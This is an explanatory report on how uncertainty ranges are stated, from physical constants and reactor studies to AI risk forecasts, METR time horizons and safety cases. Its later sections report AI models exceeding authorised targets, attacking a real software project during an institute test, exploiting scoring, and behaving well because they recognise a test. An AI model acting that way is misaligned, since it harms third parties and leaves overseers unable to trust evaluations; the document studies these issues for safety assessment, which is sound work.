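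Scientists can only allow for the errors they think of. Bailey describes a particle collider near Geneva where nobody realised for the first five years that electric current leaking from local railway lines was disturbing the magnets.

### The gravitational constant

In 1998 CODATA, the international committee that maintains official values of the physical constants, made its standard error for the gravitational constant G 12 times as large while keeping almost the same value. It had set the error at 128 parts per million in 1986, but a decade later a German laboratory published a careful measurement more than 6,000 parts per million above CODATA's value. Other new experiments disagreed too, and *A Measurement of Newton's Gravitational Constant*, by Schlamminger, Holzschuh and colleagues, reports that nobody could explain the differences.

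| Year | Official G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Standard error (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6.67259 | 128 |
| 1998 | 6.673 | 1,500 |
| 2002 | 6.6742 | 150 |
| 2006 | 6.67428 | 100 |
| 2010 | 6.67384 | 120 |
| 2022 | 6.67430 | 22 |

The value in the last row comes from *Fundamental Physical Constants* (2025), a table by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It differs from the 1986 value by two of the 1986 standard errors, so the 1986 range was probably somewhat too narrow. With hindsight, the 1998 range was far too wide, since every later value in the table is within about an eighth of the 1998 standard error of the 1998 value. But CODATA could not have known in 1998 that the German result was wrong. *Helping 'big G' get back on track* (Moore, 2001) reported new measurements that might explain that result, and the next year CODATA cut its standard error by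 a factor of 10.

The error grew again in 2010, by 20 percent. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), two new experiments with small stated errors had contradicted each other and earlier work. The committee now uses 16 measurements and multiplies all their stated errors by 3.9 so that the results agree acceptably, according to the 2022 edition of *CODATA Recommended Values* (2024). *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) gives smaller factors for other data, such as 1.7 for the frequencies of simple atoms.

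In April 2026 NIST published the result of a ten-year effort to repeat a French measurement of G, the gravitational constant. The physicist Stephan Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer towards the French value, so a colleague altered the recorded weights by a secret amount and sealed the number in an envelope. When Schlamminger opened it, his team's value was 0.0235 percent below the French one. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that the new value is closer than the French one to the official value. It is still below the official value by 2.9 times the official standard error, though the new experiment's own error may account for part of that gap.

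Physicists have long argued over whether stated uncertainties should be wide enough to be safe. Grégis reports that those who compile the physical constants reply that science progresses by finding and correcting mistakes. A wide uncertainty hides the disagreement between measurements that would lead someone to the mistake. Stating a narrower one is a good policy for people who can repeat the measurement, but an engineer who has to build something with the number now needs the safer range.

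### Reactor accident studies

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It put the error in its accident probabilities at a factor of 5 either way, and in its consequence estimates at a factor of 4.

Three years later a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The panel approved of breaking accidents down into smaller failures. It couldn't tell whether the resulting probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated". Its reasons included limited data, weak statistics and how the study treated failures that share a cause.

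Suppose each of two safety pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. Both fail together once in a million attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if a single fault always disables both. The study used the geometric mean of the two extremes for such cases, which here is about once in 32,000. That figure comes from a convention, not from data on pumps, and the true rate could be about 30 times higher or lower.

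In January 1979 the NRC stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, US power reactors had run for 400 to 500 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of its error band implied about 11 percent. One accident is therefore evidence against the estimate but does not refute it. The study also had not analysed that reactor design.

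The final version of the NRC's replacement study, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered five plants. For the most uncertain questions, such as how a containment building would behave in a severe accident, the analysts trained panels of specialists to give full probability distributions. They then weighted the distributions equally and drew random combinations of values from them. Critics of a 1987 draft had objected to how it used experts, so the analysts repeated much of that work.

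At the Surry plant in Virginia, which both studies covered, the 95th percentile for the frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant was about 19 times the 5th. That range is no wider than the factor of 25 implied by the 1975 error band. But the range for deaths soon after an accident spanned several orders of magnitude. The formal treatment of expert judgment widened the estimate most where there was the least data. Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to check whether the wider range is right.

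### How the question changes the range

Psychologists can use quiz questions to check hundreds of stated ranges. In a classic experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles of unfamiliar quantities, so half the true values should have fallen between the two estimates. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes their finding that twice as many fell outside as inside. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that across many such studies, 20 to 45 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent.

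Experts can still give ranges that are too narrow. In the 1970s, seven eminent engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and none of their 50 percent ranges contained the answer. In a survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts gave 75 percent ranges for that year's infections and deaths. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that on average fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, and that laypeople did worse. In both cases, several people predicted the same few outcomes, so one unusual event could make everyone look overconfident.

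How overconfident people's ranges are depends a good deal on how the question is worded. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared three ways of asking for an 80 percent range. One group gave the range in one step. A second group named a value they were 90 percent sure was too low and, separately, one they were 90 percent sure was too high. A third group did the same and also gave a median. The first group was the most overconfident and the third the least, probably because each extra question makes people search their memory again and recall different evidence. Even so, some ranges were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be.

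In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010), epidemiologists and ecologists gave their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then stated their own confidence that the range contained the truth. After the researchers rescaled these to 80 percent ranges, 68 percent contained the truth, a clear improvement on earlier studies. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a survey of clinicians and policy specialists, used 80 percent ranges because people tend to be less overconfident about them.

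Discussion can also widen ranges. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* found that group elicitation made specialists on New Zealand's coastal ecosystems more consistent with each other but more uncertain. One would expect this if experts learn from each other about evidence they had overlooked.

Better information does not by itself stop experts from giving ranges that are too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 official US forecasts of energy use in 1990. Those made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual values fell outside them just as often. Weather forecasters do much better because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn the result.

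Overconfidence also makes research look less useful than it is. Suppose a company expects a project to earn $1 million and believes the result will lie between zero and $2 million. It would go ahead whatever a further study found, so it sees no value in one. But if a well-calibrated range runs from a loss of $1 million to a gain of $3 million, with every value equally likely, there is a 25 percent chance of a loss, averaging $500,000. Knowing the result in advance would let the company avoid that loss, which makes the information worth $125,000.

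### Weighting experts by their record

The ice-sheet survey weighted its experts using the mathematician Roger Cooke's method. Each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for test questions from their own field. If an expert is well calibrated, about one answer in ten should fall outside their 90 percent range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Suppose two experts each give a range and a median for ten quantities. For the first expert, one true value falls outside the range, and the other nine split five and four around the medians. For the second, three true values fall below the range, three fall above it, and the other four split evenly around the medians. Cooke scores each expert by the probability that someone with perfectly calibrated ranges would do at least this badly by chance, which is 0.68 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second. To get each expert's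 weight, Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. That measure usually varies much less between experts than the calibration score does, so nobody can earn a high weight just by giving narrow ranges.

Weighting experts by their performance on test questions may produce a wider or narrower combined range than weighting them equally. Suppose three experts give 90 percent ranges of 10–20, 15–25 and 40–80. If their uncertainties follow bell curves, equal weights produce a combined range of about 12 to 73. If the third expert did badly on the test questions and gets no weight, the range shrinks to about 11 to 24. If only the third did well, the analyst drops the two narrow ranges and the result is 40 to 80.

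Performance weighting usually narrows the range. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions and scored the combined ranges on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, mostly because its ranges were narrower rather than because they contained the truth more often. The decision analyst Robert Clemen found a smaller advantage in an earlier check of this kind.

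The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. A glaciologist who can accurately estimate last decade's ice loss probably has some insight into the next decade's. It is much less clear which questions with known answers would identify experts who are good at judging the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US nonprofit, has gathered the most systematic forecasts of this kind. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the AI specialists' median was 3 percent. The groups debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their forecasts barely converged.

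A year later FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of structured debate. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing. Lohn adds that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

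Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence. If a 25 percent risk were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three years would be 98.9 percent. Under the sceptics' forecasts it would be almost 100 percent, so three years without a catastrophe favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.01. People who expect the danger to come with more capable systems would update even less.

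Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Its superforecasters put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and its specialists put it at 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But FRI's 2025 review found that the groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions. It also found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of the long-term risk, so the short-term results do not show which group's estimates of catastrophic risk to trust.

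An FRI survey published in 2025 shows how an outdated view of AI can distort a risk estimate. Biosecurity specialists put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. They said it would be 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect that before 2030, but when FRI's partners ran the test, a model had already reached that level. The specialists' conditional estimate therefore implied a risk five times as high, although that estimate has not been checked.

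Later in 2025 FRI published the first results from a panel of more than 300 specialists, which it plans to survey every month for three years. The median panellist expected AI to matter about as much as electricity by 2040. Many of the panel's questions resolve by 2030, so it should build the kind of track record that AI forecasters have lacked. That record will test forecasts of capability and adoption much sooner than forecasts of disaster.

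### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes asking experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. In his die example, the observer sees one star and two blanks. Belief in a star is then 1/6, plausibility is 4/6, and the gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for a star by all the evidence, which gives 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

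The same rules show what happens if the observer looks at a fourth face.

| What the observer knows | Belief | Plausibility | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star, 2 blanks | 1/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| The fourth face is a star | 2/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| The fourth face is blank | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| All six faces, 2 of them stars | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 | 1/3 |

The probability is the same in the top and bottom rows, though one observer has seen half the die and the other has seen all of it. Looking at a fourth face reduces ignorance whatever it shows, although a star would make the next roll harder to predict.

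Lohn uses this to reinterpret the FRI debate. Sceptics who assigned 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe, 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance would give a probability of 0.1 percent. A worried group that assigned 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 would give 25 percent. Both groups would see equally little direct evidence for catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked either group for these figures, so this interpretation is only a possibility.

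The conversion to a probability is the weak point, because Lohn's rule assumes that the unseen evidence will resemble the little that anyone has seen. In the worried group's case, 0.2 percent of the total weight determines the probability. If an analyst instead split the weight assigned to ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probability would be almost 50 percent.

Combining experts raises a similar problem. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe.

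| How the analyst treats the experts' remaining weight | Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| As evidence against | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| As evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.08 | 0.58 |

In the first row neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined evidence for one is 1 minus the share of cases in which both experts have no evidence for it, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the next two rows the experts contradict each other in 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29 of the cases. Dempster's rule discards those cases and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance. Under Yager's rule, two experts who each claim complete knowledge can therefore produce a wide range just by disagreeing.

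Dempster's rule discards conflicting evidence, which can lead to absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that the same patient has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. The rule then makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Lohn concedes that such results are an important shortcoming and that his measures may be less accurate than probabilities, but he mainly wants clearer communication.

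### The case for a single probability

Many decision theorists reply that a choice requires a single probability. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent a $20 million disaster, it is worth buying when the chance of disaster exceeds 5 percent. A report of belief 0.03 and plausibility 0.32 doesn't show whether the chance is that high, but whoever then buys the safeguard acts as if it were.

The philosopher Adam Elga made a related argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose one bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, while a second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet someone whose probability for the event runs from 0.1 to 0.9 might see no reason to take either bet, and could turn both down. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible decision rule would consider the two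 bets together. Critics can also point to dilation, in which learning something new makes a range wider.

Single probabilities are also easier to score. A forecaster who gave a 2.3 percent chance to the Mathematical Olympiad result that occurred did worse than one who gave it 8.6 percent. A forecaster who reported complete ignorance would not have been wrong, but would have provided no information.

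These are good reasons to require a single number when a decision is due, but they are weaker when the decision-maker can still gather evidence. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a die shows a star. Nobody who puts the probability at 1/3 should buy it, whether they have seen three of the die's faces or all six. But for someone who has seen three, looking at a fourth has a 1/3 chance of raising the probability to 1/2, which would make the ticket worth buying for an average gain of 10 cents. The look is therefore worth about 3 cents to that person and nothing to someone who has seen all six.

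Supporters of single probabilities can handle this by assigning a probability to each possible number of stars. They then need to report more than the 1/3, so the two camps disagree more about how an expert should write the information down than about what the expert should disclose.

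## What tests of AI systems do to the range

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe for 2100 yet, but a tester can run an AI system thousands of times and count how often it fails. This narrows the range of estimates for its failure rate in real use only if the test resembles real use, and newer models are getting better at telling the two apart. Otherwise, it narrows the range only for the test itself.

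### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester runs a system 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent and the trials were independent, a clean record would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make it less likely still. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of clean trials:

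upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

Three thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million takes three million such trials. If each trial lasts an hour, three million trials take more than 340 years of running time, though a tester with enough computers can run many at once. In a test of 300 trials, a single failure would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

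OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. An improvement that large is unlikely to be luck, because even in a test of ten independent cases, a system with a 48 percent failure rate would have no failures only about once in 700 tries. But zero failures in 100 cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with 0.3 percent.

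Testers often run the same task several times, and those runs are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed results split evenly between success and failure, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 2/3.

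Suppose the failures in a safety test cluster as strongly, and the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation, or 1 + 9 × 2/3 = 7. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

Real use can also differ from the test. If one real use in twenty is of a kind the test did not cover, and the tester knows nothing about those uses, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6 percent. A million more trials of the same kind would lower it only to about 5 percent.

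Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and clarified which tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. In a study from November 2026 listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

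The inspector gave a system a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous system would misbehave in 5 percent of trials, it would get through 100 trials without a failure only 0.6 percent of the time. A clean record would therefore lower the inspector's estimate from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous system would recognise every trial and behave well throughout. Such a system's chance of a clean record rises to about 10.5 percent, so a clean record lowers the suspicion only to 0.55 percent. More clean trials of the same kind could lower it to 0.52 percent but no further. To learn more, the inspector has to make the trials harder to recognise.

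In results OpenAI published in November 2026, its GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. The same score is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test more often, so the range for its behaviour in use should be wider than before.

The UK's AI Security Institute met a similar problem when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would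 be harmful. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, unless it disbelieved the testers.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may come from their suspicion that they were being tested, so the range for how they would act outside a test did not narrow by as much as the estimated attack rate fell.

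### The time horizon and its interval

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which many people use to follow the progress of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

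METR uses about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and estimates the time for the rest. Each agent tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the agent succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours. The 80 percent horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

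To compute an interval, a program draws at random 80 times from the 80 families, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

This works less well for an agent that can do nearly everything on the list. Suppose it regularly fails only the tasks in three of the 80 families. The chance that a random draw misses all three is (1 − 3/80)⁸⁰, or about 5 percent. Such a draw contains almost no evidence of where the agent's ability ends, so the top of the interval depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

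The intervals widened as models became too capable for the tasks to measure well. A typical interval runs from about half the estimate to about double. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, *The Autonomous Frontier* gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is more than four times the estimate. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, though none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

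The interval covers only the luck of which tasks and attempts METR happened to have. In March METR (2026) examined how much other choices matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often up or down by a factor of 2 |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Use only tasks that were never public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
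| Correct for errors in people's times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

Most of the alternatives stayed inside the published interval, so METR still considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. But the other corrections mostly point downwards, so an analyst who allowed for them would lower the estimate as well as widen the range. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent results. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone.

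With the standard curve, better results can lower an agent's 50 percent horizon. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and the curve flattens to fit those failures. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled.

Forecasting adds more uncertainty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to the same data. They fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts. Under the standard model, in which growth is exponential, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. A 12-hour horizon would then grow to between about 60 and 115 hours in a year. That range assumes the standard model is right, so allowing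 for the other three widens it.

### Getting the best out of a model

A test score depends on the tools, instructions and computing time that the tester gives the model. Drawing out the model's best performance is called elicitation. If testers do it badly, the score understates what someone else could achieve with the same model.

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that raising a model's budget in simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders use. If so, an outside test on a small budget may reveal little about what the developer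 can do.

Refusals also hide ability. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of dangerous problems and refuses another 25 percent. Someone who got around its refusals might get it to solve anywhere from 40 to 65 percent. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests, which gives the top of that range.

Closer checking can lower a score too. METR looks for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a result. Better elicitation mostly raises the estimate, though, because nobody can show that they have found the best possible way to use a model. For the same reason, a score is a much firmer lower bound on ability than an upper bound.

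### Trials with people

Uplift is how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, because a model's score is not enough to determine it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks of a kind used in virus research. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, or about four people against five. With so few successes, the ratio of the first rate to the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8.

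More people completed individual tasks. Pooling those results, the researchers estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial narrowed the range for this group and these tasks. The result makes a tenfold uplift very unlikely, but it is consistent with both a doubling and no effect. It is also lower than one might have estimated from written tests, on which a model had already matched a top team of virologists. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

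Trials can also become less informative as AI improves. In METR's first trial with experienced open-source programmers, in early 2025, AI tools made them about 20 percent slower, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but considered its data unreliable, mainly because more programmers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026).

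Programmers who decline to join a trial are probably the ones who gain most from AI. Suppose half of all programmers save 10 percent of their time with AI and half save 50 percent. The average saving is 30 percent, but if everyone in the second group refused to join, the trial would show 10 percent. Recruiting more volunteers would only narrow the interval around 10 percent. METR was right to treat the second trial as weak evidence, although this left a wider range for the current effect than the first trial had given for early 2025.

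### From test scores to harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* multiplies experts' estimates for each step between a test score and yearly damage. If the steps are independent, the squares of their uncertainties, measured on a logarithmic scale, add up, as they did in the earthquake studies.

In an invented example with three steps, the widest one dominates:

| Step | 95th fractile ÷ 5th fractile | Share of the total variance |
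|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 10 | 29% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 3 | 7% |
| Damage per successful attack | 30 | 64% |
| Damage per year | 70 | 100% |

Tests of an AI system mainly inform the second row. If better tests cut its ratio from 3 to 1.5, the ratio for yearly damage falls only from 70 to 62. An analyst who wants a narrower range would do better to collect figures on past damage. The assumption that the three steps are independent matters far more than better tests. If all three rose and fell together, the final ratio would be 10 × 3 × 30, or 900, rather than 70.

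### An outside estimate with inside data

Outsiders can usually test only the models that a company releases. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test results for unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

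METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It compared the growth of that score since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with 95% interval | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
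| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's judgement gives a wider range than the statistical interval because the interval assumes one way of analysing the scores. The figure of 1.4 has at least two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

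How fast recent progress looks also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's analysis of public data found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. METR's baseline period includes those months, so the recent pace would look even faster compared with an earlier, slower period.

The internal scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that ability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grown at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that argument hard to maintain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

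METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is much wider than that forecast and barely overlaps it. The two may measure slightly different things, since METR attributes only about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But counting only 80 percent of the gain from 1 to 1.9 still gives a speed-up of about 1.7.

Anthropic's private figures were less certain than its public statement suggested. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2, and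 the private range included values above and below it.

Readers should use a wider range than METR does, because METR may have misread evidence that nobody else can check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the removed evidence included the reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI.

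Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, used the published result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must now be working. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress depends on better methods as well as on computing power, which has not sped up. To double overall progress, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
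3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the figure may be about 10.

The squaring in the second step adds most of the spread, because it turns a range spanning a factor of 1.5 into one spanning 2.25. Squaring assumes that labour matters as much as computing power, in which case labour must rise sixfold for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. The figure falls to about 5 if labour's share of the work is 60 percent and rises to about 10 if it is 40 percent. Cotra calls her result very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

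Four months earlier, METR (2026) had used public data to estimate a similar quantity at 2.33 to 2.91. One version of the calculation assumed that researchers had spent half their time on code and now produced eight times as much of it, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83. The range covered several formulas for combining code with other work, but not uncertainty about the inputs. METR noted that the new code might be wordier than the old, which would make the estimate too high, and that AI might help with other work, which would make it too low.

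If researchers had spent 70 percent of their time on code, the same formula would give 4.3, well outside the range. Anthropic's models improved between July and November, which may explain part of the gap between 2.9 and 10. The rest probably comes from assumptions that the July range left out.

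## Stating confidence in an AI safety case

Someone has to argue from a test result to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, and any step in that argument may be wrong. A safety case sets out the steps so that a reviewer can check them. When the reviewer finds weak steps, confidence in the conclusion falls, and the range of defensible probabilities for it usually widens.

### From the top claim to a test result

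*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is safe to release because it can't give attackers serious help. That argument would be hard to defend for the strongest models of 2026, some of which carried out cyberattacks during tests, but the template clearly shows how the parts of a safety case fit together.

The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer then works down to something testable:

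1. Cyberattacks are either of a known kind or new, so the developer has to rule out unacceptable risk from both.
2. For the known kinds, the developer lists specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One is that the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
3. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for that danger, such as exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
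4. The developer runs the tests and reports that the model scored no higher than an apprentice.

The result supports the top claim only if several other statements, which safety engineers call side claims, are true. The list of dangers must include the easiest attacks, the exercises must resemble real attacks, and the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. The developer can't test in advance for new kinds of attack, so it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

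Goemans and colleagues treated every claim as either true or false, and suggested adding probabilities in later work. They also didn't put a number on acceptable risk, because they thought nobody could yet measure it reliably. A person deciding on a release would still want to know how sure the developer is.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason a step in the argument may fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Suppose a developer claims it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cites a successful drill.

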